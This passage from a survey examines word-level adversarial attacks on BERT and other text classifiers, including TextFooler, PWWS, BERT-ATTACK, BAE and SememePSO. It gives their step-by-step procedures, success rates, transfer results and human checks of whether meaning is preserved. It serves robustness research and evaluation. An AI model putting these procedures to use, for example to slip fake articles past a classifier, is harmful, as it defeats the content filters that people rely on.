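| MultiNLI, mismatched | 12 | 82.1% | 8.3% | 89.9% | 14.6% | 86 |

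Some statements in the paper make the attack look better than these tables do. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler brought almost all models below 10% accuracy, but BERT stayed above 10% on four of the five classification sets. They also write that the IMDB attacks changed ten words or fewer per review. That fits the convolutional network, but for BERT, 6.1% of a 215-word review is about 13 words. On AG's News, the attack changed nine or ten words of a 43-word item, which is a substantial rewrite.

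BERT was slightly more robust than the older classifiers on IMDB. The attack reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words, and the LSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1%. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 13.6%, and the attack needed about twice as many queries. On SNLI, BERT no longer had an advantage. Its accuracy after the attack was 4.0%, compared with 3.5% for InferSent and 5.1% for ESIM.

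Under attack, all three classifiers stayed most accurate on the fake-news set. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make a real article look fake to the model but had much more trouble making a fake one look real. Averaging accuracy over both labels hides this difference, which would matter a great deal to someone trying to get fake articles past a filter.

TextFooler also outperformed earlier attacks in settings where they had been tested. Against an LSTM on IMDB, it succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded 97.0% of the time and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, TextFooler's success rate was 95.8% and the genetic attack's was 70.0%. The SNLI comparison is uneven, though, because any wrong label counted as a success for TextFooler, while "neutral" did not count for the genetic attack. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) also object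 in *Searching for a Search Method* that the two attacks use different checks on the altered text, so a higher success rate might come from looser checks rather than a better search.

### Why a near-synonym changes BERT's answer

TextFooler often replaces words with ones that are rare in BERT's fine-tuning data. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler on versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, then counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the training data. For AG News, the median was 736 occurrences for original words and 18 for replacements. For Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

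Hauser and colleagues also checked which label each word appeared under most often, adjusting for the amount of text under each label. In AG News, 67% of the original words were most frequent under the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is the rate expected by chance with four topics. So a typical swap replaced a word that BERT had good reason to associate with the correct topic with a rare word that carried little evidence for it. They remark that it would be no surprise if such swaps fooled a model that only counts words. BERT reads words in context and has seen far more text in pretraining, so one might have hoped it would be harder to fool.

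BERT may be relatively resistant to attacks in classification because it relies on more of the words. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, found that models in the BERT family spread their attention over more words than older networks, which often focus on a few keywords. An attacker then has to change more words to change the prediction, and TextFooler did change more words against BERT on all five classification sets.

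### Which parts of the attack matter

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's word-importance ranking by choosing words at random instead, while keeping the replacement procedure and the share of words changed the same.

| Dataset | BERT's original accuracy | After attack, ranked words | After attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
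| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On MR, the random version overturned only about 21% of BERT's correct answers, while the full attack overturned 87%. Most small sets of synonym swaps therefore don't change BERT's answer, and TextFooler succeeds by finding the ones that do.

The size of this effect depends on holding the number of changes fixed. Yoo and colleagues let each attack continue through the whole text if necessary, and used much stricter similarity checks. Against BERT on MR, random order then succeeded on 17.6% of sentences and deletion ranking on 17.0%. On Yelp, the figures were 29.9% and 33.7%. Random order changed more words, 8.2% of a Yelp review compared with 6.9% for deletion ranking. When they took replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings that supplied many more usable swaps, deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews and random order on 72.3%. Ranking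 is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants to change few words or has a wide choice of replacements.

Ranking the words only once also keeps the number of queries low on long texts. A full greedy search tries every remaining word again after each swap, so the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length. On Yelp, with replacements from embeddings, Yoo and colleagues found that full greedy search raised the success rate against BERT from 33.7% to 39.5% but raised the average number of queries from 189 to 810. The genetic search needed 5,098 queries to reach 37.6%.

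Removing the sentence-similarity check had a smaller effect in Jin and colleagues' tests. BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. The check filtered out some absurd candidates. In "melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. But the check also let through "their computer animated face are very affective" as a version of "their computer animated faces are very expressive".

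TextFooler's similarity check is weak because it compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original, so the meaning can drift a little with every swap. The released code lets each swap turn the sentence vector by up to half a radian, about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88. Three swaps could in principle turn it by 86 degrees, leaving a similarity of only 0.07 to the original, even though each swap passed the check.

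Hauser and colleagues measured how much the attack owes to this. They kept the thresholds the same and changed only the text that served as the reference:

| Sentence check | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Against the previous version, as released | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The check as released stopped almost nothing. When it used the comparison that the definition of an adversarial example requires, the attack on AG News failed three times out of four. TextFooler's headline figures therefore measure BERT's accuracy under a looser constraint than the formal definition sets. Jin and colleagues' judges mostly accepted the altered sentences, but Hauser and colleagues dispute that these sentences keep their original meaning.

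### Why short hypotheses give way

In entailment tasks, TextFooler edits only the second sentence (the hypothesis), not the first (the premise). An SNLI hypothesis averages eight words, so changing 18.5% of them means changing one or two. Even so, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 4.0%, lower than on any of the classification datasets.

A long review usually repeats its opinion, so a model that misreads one phrase can rely on others. But an SNLI hypothesis such as "The child is at the beach" makes a single claim, and nearly every content word is essential to it. In the random-word test, swaps in random positions overturned about 34% of BERT's correct answers on SNLI, compared with 21% on MR and 14% on AG's News. An attacker also has two wrong labels to aim for on SNLI, but only one on a film review.

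The sentence check gives little protection here. Jin and colleagues found that the similarity score becomes stable only above about ten words, and removing the check changed BERT's SNLI accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. Their altered hypotheses had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for IMDB reviews. TextAttack's version of the check compares windows of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so it would skip most SNLI hypotheses and the 12-word film review above.

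BERT is clearly wrong on some of the altered examples. In one pair, the premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball." The hypothesis "The child is at the beach" is neutral, since a child can hold a beach ball anywhere. TextFooler changed it to "The youngster is at the shore", which is also neutral, but BERT changed its prediction from neutral to entailment.

Other swaps change the correct label, because entailment depends on how much a word covers. Replacing a word with a broader one can keep a sentence true, while replacing it with a narrower or neighbouring one can make it false. Embeddings measure closeness but don't record which of these relations holds. TextFooler once replaced "biking" with "motorcycle" in "A man with headphones is biking." Jin and colleagues list this as a grammatical error, caused by a word that can be a noun or a verb. But correcting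 the grammar to "motorcycling" wouldn't preserve the label. If the premise showed a man on a bicycle, the original hypothesis would follow from it and the new one would contradict it. If the model then correctly changed its answer, the attack would still count as a success. BERT's 4.0% on SNLI is therefore a less reliable measure of its weakness than its 11.5% on MR.

### Can other researchers reuse the examples?

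Running TextFooler on a new model takes dozens of queries for a short entailment pair and thousands for a long news article. Saving the examples that fooled one model and reusing them as a fixed test for others would be much easier, but the test is useful only if those examples also fool other models. Jin and colleagues offer their altered texts for direct use as benchmark data in the project notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *TextFooler*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software.

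Jin and colleagues gave each model the examples that had fooled the other two. The table shows the receiving model's accuracy on those examples, so a lower figure means that more of them transferred.

| Dataset | Examples made against | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional network | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | Convolutional network 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
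| IMDB | BERT | Convolutional network 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

Jin and colleagues call this moderate transfer, but on IMDB it is slight. BERT scored 90.2% on altered reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, almost the same as its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. The comparison is not exact, because the attack starts only from reviews that the convolutional network got right, and these may be easier than average.

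Transfer was stronger on SNLI, and other attacks show the same pattern. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports that BERT scored between 77% and 81% on IMDB examples made against an LSTM, but only 59% to 61% on the equivalent SNLI examples. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because if a swap changes the correct label, a second model that gives the new correct label will also count as fooled.

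Jin and colleagues also conclude that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best to other models, but their figures give little support for this. They tested each of the four older models on examples made against BERT and on examples made against one other model. Only ESIM's accuracy fell further on the BERT examples.

Yuan and colleagues studied transfer on a larger scale, with 63 classifiers and two other word-replacement attacks. On AG News, examples that one of these attacks made against LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while examples it made against BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. How a model splits text into words, pieces or characters affected transfer more than its architecture or size did. A fixed test built on an LSTM would therefore make BERT look more robust than a test built on another BERT would, and the choice of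 model used to build the test could change which classifier scores higher.

Even an almost identical surrogate gives misleading results. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a fine-tuned BERT with TextFooler and saved the altered texts. They then fine-tuned BERT again, changing only the random seed, and tested the new copy both on the saved texts and with a fresh attack. SST-2 is another set of single sentences from film reviews.

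| Dataset | First BERT under attack | New copy on the saved texts | New copy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.7% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |

The copy trained with a new seed is as weak against a fresh attack as the original model, even though it does much better on the saved IMDB texts. TextFooler's stopping rule helps explain the difference. The search ends at the first swap that changes the label, so its examples lie close to the attacked model's decision boundary, and a new seed moves that boundary slightly. Si and colleagues found the same problem with BERT and RoBERTa models retrained on attacked texts, which did well on the saved examples but poorly when attacked again.

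Researchers can still use a saved set of adversarial examples to find errors that several models share. A low score on the set shows a weakness in any model if the labels are correct, but a high score may mean only that the model differs from the surrogate. To measure a new model's after-attack accuracy or test a defence, researchers have to rerun the attack on that model.

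## What did later word-replacement attacks improve?

Several other word-replacement attacks published in 2019 and 2020 kept much of TextFooler's design but changed parts of it. PWWS ranks the words differently, BERT-ATTACK and BAE get their replacements from a language model, and SememePSO changes both the source of replacements and the search. Each paper reported better results than earlier attacks. As with TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack, the gains could come from a better search or from looser checks.

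### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the library of that name, split every attack into four parts. Besides a goal and constraints, an attack has a transformation, which proposes changes to the text, and a search method, which decides which of the permitted changes to try. The library builds 16 published attacks this way. Its versions of TextFooler and the genetic attack look like this:

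| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Swap a word for one of its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings | Swap a word for one of its 8 nearest neighbours in the same embeddings |
| Constraints | Word similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech, though nouns and verbs may trade places; each swap turns the sentence vector by at most half a radian | Word similarity of at least 0.75; no more than 20% of words changed; the new word is among the four that a language model finds likeliest in that position |
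| Search | Greedy, starting with the word whose deletion matters most | Genetic, with 60 texts and up to 20 generations |

Both versions also change each word at most once.

The two attacks use the same embeddings, but the genetic attack accepts far fewer words from them. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the genetic attack's language-model check alone removes about 65% of the candidates.

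The number of candidates matters because the possible texts multiply. If a text has W replaceable words and each has T substitutes, the number of altered versions is

(T + 1)^W − 1

If a text has ten replaceable words with three substitutes each, an attack can produce about a million texts, counting those that leave some words unchanged. With eleven substitutes each, it can produce about 62 billion. A longer list of substitutes gives any search more chances to find an error, regardless of how good the search is.

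### PWWS: ranking words by the swaps available

TextFooler ranks words by how much the model relies on them. But an important word may have no useful synonym, while a less important one may have a very damaging one. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took both into account. Their attack, PWWS, works as follows:

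1. Look up each word's synonyms in WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. For a name, add a name of the same type that is common in texts with other labels.
2. Try every candidate in the original text and keep the one that most lowers the model's probability for the correct label. Call this drop ΔPᵢ.
3. Replace each word with an "unknown" placeholder and measure the drop in the same probability. This is the word's saliency, Sᵢ.
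4. Score each word by Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × e^(Sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(Sₖ).
5. Make the chosen swaps in order of score until the label changes.

Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.5, but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.1. Another has a saliency of 0.1, and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.3. Without the shared denominator, their scores are 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.16 and 0.3 × e^0.1 = 0.33. PWWS therefore starts with the second word, whereas a ranking by saliency alone would start with the first. Because saliencies are differences between probabilities, they rarely differ by much. Their exponential weights therefore stay close together, and the order depends mostly on ΔP.

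Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional networks and LSTMs. On IMDB, it cut one LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by changing 3.4% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone lowered accuracy to 3.9% and changed 4.7% of the words. One successful attack changed "funny" to "laughable" in a positive review. "Laughable" is a doubtful synonym, although the reviewer went on to recommend the film highly.

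The name swaps in step 1 need a labelled dataset, which an outside attacker may not have, so TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves them out.

PWWS also has to try every synonym of every word before making its first change. In tests against BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, Yoo and colleagues found that using PWWS ranking instead of deletion ranking raised the success rate from 91.9% to 95.1% and the average number of queries from 364 to 1,300. They question whether PWWS ranking is worth using, since a full greedy search succeeded slightly more often on average and needed fewer queries in 8 of their 15 comparisons.

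### BERT-ATTACK and BAE: asking BERT for replacements

Embeddings and dictionaries list the same substitutes for a word regardless of the sentence it appears in. A list of synonyms for "poor" might include "broke", which doesn't fit in "The restaurant service was poor". BERT learned during pretraining to predict missing words from their context, so two groups used one copy of BERT to generate replacements that would fool another.

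Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, designed the following procedure:

1. Replace each word in turn with BERT's mask symbol and measure the drop in the target model's score for the correct label. Keep only the highest-ranked words.
2. Run the pretrained BERT once on the complete, unmasked text, and take its likeliest words for each position.
3. Remove stop words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms.
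4. If the tokeniser splits a word into several pieces, combine the predictions for the pieces and keep the combinations that BERT finds most plausible.
5. Try the candidates for the top-ranked word on the target model. Stop at the first one that changes the label. Otherwise keep the most damaging swap and go on to the next word.

Leaving the text unmasked in step 2 lets BERT use the original word when predicting replacements. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might be as likely to predict "dog" as "cat".

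The table compares BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler as attacks on fine-tuned BERT, using the figures Li and colleagues give for both. The success rates are calculated from their accuracy figures, and the entailment results are for attacks on the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Success, BERT-ATTACK | Success, TextFooler | Words changed, BERT-ATTACK | Words changed, TextFooler | Queries, BERT-ATTACK | Queries, TextFooler |
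|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | 84.2% | 80.3% | 1.1% | 11.7% | 1,558 | 4,403 |
| Yelp | 94.7% | 93.1% | 4.1% | 12.8% | 273 | 743 |
| IMDB | 87.5% | 85.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 454 | 1,134 |
| AG's News | 88.7% | 86.7% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 213 | 357 |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 95.5% | 12.4% | 18.5% | 16 | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 90.7% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 19 | 78 |

BERT-ATTACK's success rates are only a few points higher than TextFooler's, and its rate on SNLI is lower. Li and colleagues suggest that SNLI's very short sentences give BERT too little context to propose sensible words. The larger improvement is that BERT-ATTACK changes fewer words. In fake-news articles averaging 885 words, it changed about 10 words and TextFooler about 104. It also saves queries by stopping at the first successful candidate, whereas TextFooler tests all of a word's candidates and picks the most similar.

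But BERT-ATTACK's checks are loose. It has no part-of-speech check, and TextAttack's version requires a cosine similarity of only 0.2 between the original and altered texts. The antonym filter isn't used for entailment tasks. When people labelled 100 altered MultiNLI pairs, their majority answer matched the original label for 70%, compared with 90% for unaltered pairs. On IMDB the drop was smaller, from 91% to 85%. In one published example, the hypothesis is that all the rooms have balconies, and the attack changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". BERT's prediction changed from contradiction to neutral, which is arguably the better answer.

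Garg and Ramakrishnan's *BAE* (2020) added word insertion to word replacement. Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them. To replace a word or insert a new one beside it, BAE puts a mask symbol in the text and takes BERT's 50 most likely words for that position. Because the mask hides the original word, BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE relies on a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 to reject such swaps, and also requires replacements to keep the original part of speech.

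The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after attack in Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| BAE, replace only | 44.1% | 31.0% | 46.0% |
| BAE, insert only | 32.1% | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| BAE, replace or insert at each word | 20.3% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
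| BAE, replace and then insert | 19.2% | 12.0% | 16.0% |

With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words predicted by BERT may not disturb a classifier that started from the same parameters. Insertion alone beat TextFooler on five of the seven datasets, by about ten points on Amazon reviews and on TREC, a dataset for classifying questions by type. The two modes that combine replacement and insertion beat TextFooler on all seven, but they also search a larger set of changes.

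BAE's sentences read better than TextFooler's. Given the positive review "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE's insertions produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT labelled negative. On two datasets, judges rated the naturalness of BAE's replacements at about 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 for TextFooler's and about 4.3 for the original texts.

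*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) dealt with the masking problem by giving BERT the original sentence and the masked copy together. It then kept only the suggestions that were also close to the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings. BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR was 10.7%, only slightly lower than the 11.5% under TextFooler. Grammar changed more, with the new attack increasing the number of grammatical errors on SNLI by 1.9%, compared with 9.7% for TextFooler.

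### SememePSO: more substitutes and a swarm

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacements from HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

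HowNet supplied 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, while WordNet and the genetic attack's method each supplied about three. WordNet had no substitutes for "pie", but HowNet had more than 60, including "cake", "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Words that share sememes therefore often belong to the same category, a much looser relation than synonymy. Replacing "pie" with "ham" would usually change the correct answer in an entailment task.

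The search is an adaptation of particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Each particle is one altered version of the text:

1. Make 60 copies of the text and replace one random word in each. Give every word position a random "velocity" v between −1 and 1.
2. Score each copy by the probability that the target model gives to the wrong label. Record each particle's best version so far and the best version in the whole swarm.
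3. Stop if any copy gets the wrong label.
4. Update each velocity to ωv + (1 − ω)(a + b). Here a is 1 if the particle's current word matches its own best version and −1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the swarm's best version. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search.
5. Decide at random whether the particle moves towards its own best version, and then whether it moves towards the swarm's best. In a move, it copies each word with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). Moves towards the particle's own best are likelier early on, and moves towards the swarm's best are likelier later.
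6. Replace one more random word with probability 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words already changed, then return to step 2. Give up after 20 rounds.

The last rule limits how much random changes can alter a text. A text with a quarter of its words changed gets another random change half the time, and one with half its words changed gets none.

Against BERT, SememePSO succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews while changing 3.7% of the words, on 91.2% of SST-2 sentences while changing 8.2%, and on 78.9% of SNLI pairs while changing 11.7%. Zang and colleagues also tested the attack's two new parts separately, which most attack papers of the time did not do. Their comparison used the greedy search from PWWS.

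| Replacements | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| HowNet | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

Both the swarm search and the larger supply of substitutes helped. The swarm mattered more on long reviews, where there are many combinations to explore, and the substitutes mattered more on short SNLI hypotheses. But the comparison didn't limit the number of queries. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp, particle swarm search with HowNet replacements averaged 62,346 queries per successful attack on BERT. Ranking words by deletion averaged 364, and its success rate was less than five points lower.

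### Better searches or looser replacements?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack. They ran both search methods against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, using the same replacements and constraints for both. They then repeated the test with the constraints of TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler.

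| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a slightly higher success rate than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, by less than four points. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, so TextFooler's higher published success rates came from accepting looser replacements. TextFooler's improvement was in speed, since its search found nearly as many adversarial examples with about one-fortieth of the queries.

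Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more search methods and three sources of replacements. These are their success rates against BERT on MR:

| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet | Queries with HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking, as in TextFooler | 17.0% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 59 |
| PWWS ranking | 21.0% | 58.2% | 73.6% | 205 |
| Full greedy search | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 214 |
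| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic search | 21.8% | 65.6% | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% | 2,039 |

Embeddings supply few replacement words, and with them the best search beats the worst by less than five points. With HowNet, which supplies many more, the gap is 29 points, so a good search matters when there are many words to search. Even with HowNet, ordinary beam search comes within about a point of the particle swarm using less than a third of the queries. The choice of replacements makes a larger difference than the choice of search, since the same particle swarm succeeds on 21.8% of sentences with one source of words and 82.4% with another. The source doesn't account for that whole gap, because the columns also differ somewhat in their similarity checks.

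Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's constraints on word replacements, and its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But human judges found that the share of its successful examples that kept their original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough rate of valid successes, which fell slightly, from 49% to 47%, so all of the apparent improvement came from examples that were not adversarial because their correct label had changed.

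The same calculation gives about 43% for PWWS and 66% for SememePSO. These are rough estimates, because the human judgements cover only 200 examples per attack and judges gave the expected label to only 90% of unaltered sentences. But SememePSO's lead is large enough that it probably found more genuine errors on sentiment than the attacks it was compared with. Zang and colleagues did not run a human check on SNLI, where HowNet's broad categories are riskier.

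### Why published success rates are hard to rank

The measured success rate of the same attack varies between tests. For TextFooler against BERT on MR, the rate is 86.6% based on Jin and colleagues' original figures, 88.7% in a rerun in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack paper, 91.1% in the controlled comparison above, and 64.0% when calculated from the accuracies in Garg and Ramakrishnan's table. These tests used separately trained copies of BERT and different software. The 27-point range is much wider than most of the gaps between BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler.

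The genetic attack's success rate varies even more. When TextAttack's developers ran a faster version of the attack with its own strict language check, it succeeded on 40.7% of MR sentences against BERT. Genetic search with TextFooler's constraints succeeded on 95.0%. A ranking of attacks could therefore place the genetic attack near the bottom or near the top, depending on which figure was used.

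A ranking of attacks is meaningful only if they all face the same model and texts, choose from the same replacements, pass the same checks and have the same query limit. The ranking can also change with the size of that limit. Yoo and colleagues found that on reviews, word ranking works best when the attacker has few queries, while slower searches work better when it has more. They recommend beam search for a sentence or two and word ranking for longer texts. BERT-ATTACK changed the source of replacements, the checks and the stopping rule together, so we can't tell from the published comparison with TextFooler how much each change mattered.

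### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still reuse many of these parts. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again uses word-level evolutionary search. It builds on attacks including CLARE, which uses RoBERTa to replace words, insert them or merge neighbouring ones. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) uses pretrained language models to revise a text repeatedly, with an objective that rewards both misclassification and natural wording.

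Other researchers have gone back to embeddings. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, takes synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings because a masked language model can suggest words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. It uses BERT-ATTACK's method only for words that the embeddings don't cover. *Breaking the Reviewer* uses BERT-ATTACK unchanged, alongside TextFooler.

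Some attacks now use a chat model to write the replacements. *FLEX* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, uses GPT-3.5 to replace the most significant word in a question with a similar one. In the four-part scheme, the prompt supplies the transformation, and its only stated constraint is to keep the original meaning.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks large language models used as classifiers and compares its word substitutions with three other methods. In Self-Fool Word Sub, the target model itself rewrites the text with synonyms and then classifies the result, with up to 20 attempts. The other two, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, suit services that return a label without a confidence score. They first change many words at once to make the model misclassify the text, then bring the text closer to its original meaning while trying to keep the wrong label.

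## Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

A changed answer is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same, so someone has to read the altered texts before a success rate means much. Jin and colleagues checked TextFooler this way, using 100 altered MR sentences made to fool an LSTM and 100 altered SNLI pairs made to fool BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task after passing a test batch.

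| Judges' assessment | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the altered text as for the original | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity of the altered text to the original (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of the original text (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered text (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |

The judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). For 100 sentences, an average of 0.91 could mean that 91 were similar and 9 dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous.

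These results look reassuring, but they come from very few judges. The MR sentences also came from the attack on the LSTM, which changed a smaller share of the words (14.9%) than the attack on BERT did (16.7%).

### Similar is not the same as unchanged

Morris and colleagues objected to asking about similarity because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Instead, they showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset.

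Morris and colleagues proposed that an altered text's ratings should average at least 4, or "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 across three sets of reviews, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. The two attacks are only roughly comparable because the genetic attack's examples targeted an LSTM and TextFooler's targeted BERT. Workers also disagreed a good deal, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

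A film review altered by TextFooler shows how changing a single word can make an example invalid. The original called a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT labelled it negative with 83.9% confidence. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT labelled the new version positive with 99.8% confidence. The two words have similar meanings in a sentence like "we had hardly arrived", but in front of "memorable" the swap turns a forgettable film into one that is memorable, if only slightly. This breaks the constraint that the meaning stay the same, and a reader could reasonably call the new sentence positive, but the attack still counts as a success.

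LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". Judges shown a mix of real and altered MR sentences classified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

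### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but applies stricter checks:

- The replacement word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, up from 0.5.
- The two sentences must have a similarity of at least 0.98, as measured by a version of BERT trained to compare meanings.
- LanguageTool must find no new grammatical errors.

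Morris and colleagues set the two thresholds from people's ratings. Workers first rated whether swapping one word for another would preserve a sentence's meaning, which led to the word threshold of 0.9. With that fixed, the researchers generated examples at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and workers rated 100 from each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

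The table gives success rates against BERT, including versions of TFAdjusted with one check removed.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| TFAdjusted without the word check | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |

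The word check reduced the success rate most on every dataset, and the grammar check had almost no effect. On IMDB, removing only the word check brought the success rate back above TextFooler's.

The remaining examples preserved meaning better, with average ratings of 4.18 on MR and 4.06 on IMDB, although Yelp's 3.94 was just below the threshold. Judges' accuracy at telling real MR sentences from altered ones dropped to 58.8%. But there were far fewer examples. In ten randomly chosen MR attempts that Morris and colleagues print in full, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once, by changing "clever bits" to "clever traits".

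### Robust models or discarded attacks?

Morris and colleagues concluded that models are relatively robust to existing synonym attacks when the altered text has to preserve meaning and grammar. But TFAdjusted's thresholds may also reject valid attacks, which would make BERT look more robust than it is.

Hauser and colleagues raise this second possibility, although they too think BERT is robust. They point out that a threshold set where the average rating reaches "agree" also rejects any good swaps that score below it, and their own workers accepted a number of these. They therefore tried milder thresholds on TextFooler, comparing each altered text with the original rather than with the previous version. With a minimum word similarity of 0.7 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.90, the attack succeeded on 11.6% of AG News items and 25.2% of Yelp reviews. Raising the word threshold to 0.8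 cut these figures to 7.5% and 11.1%. The sentence scores come from a different encoder than TFAdjusted's, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable, but the success rates are low here too.

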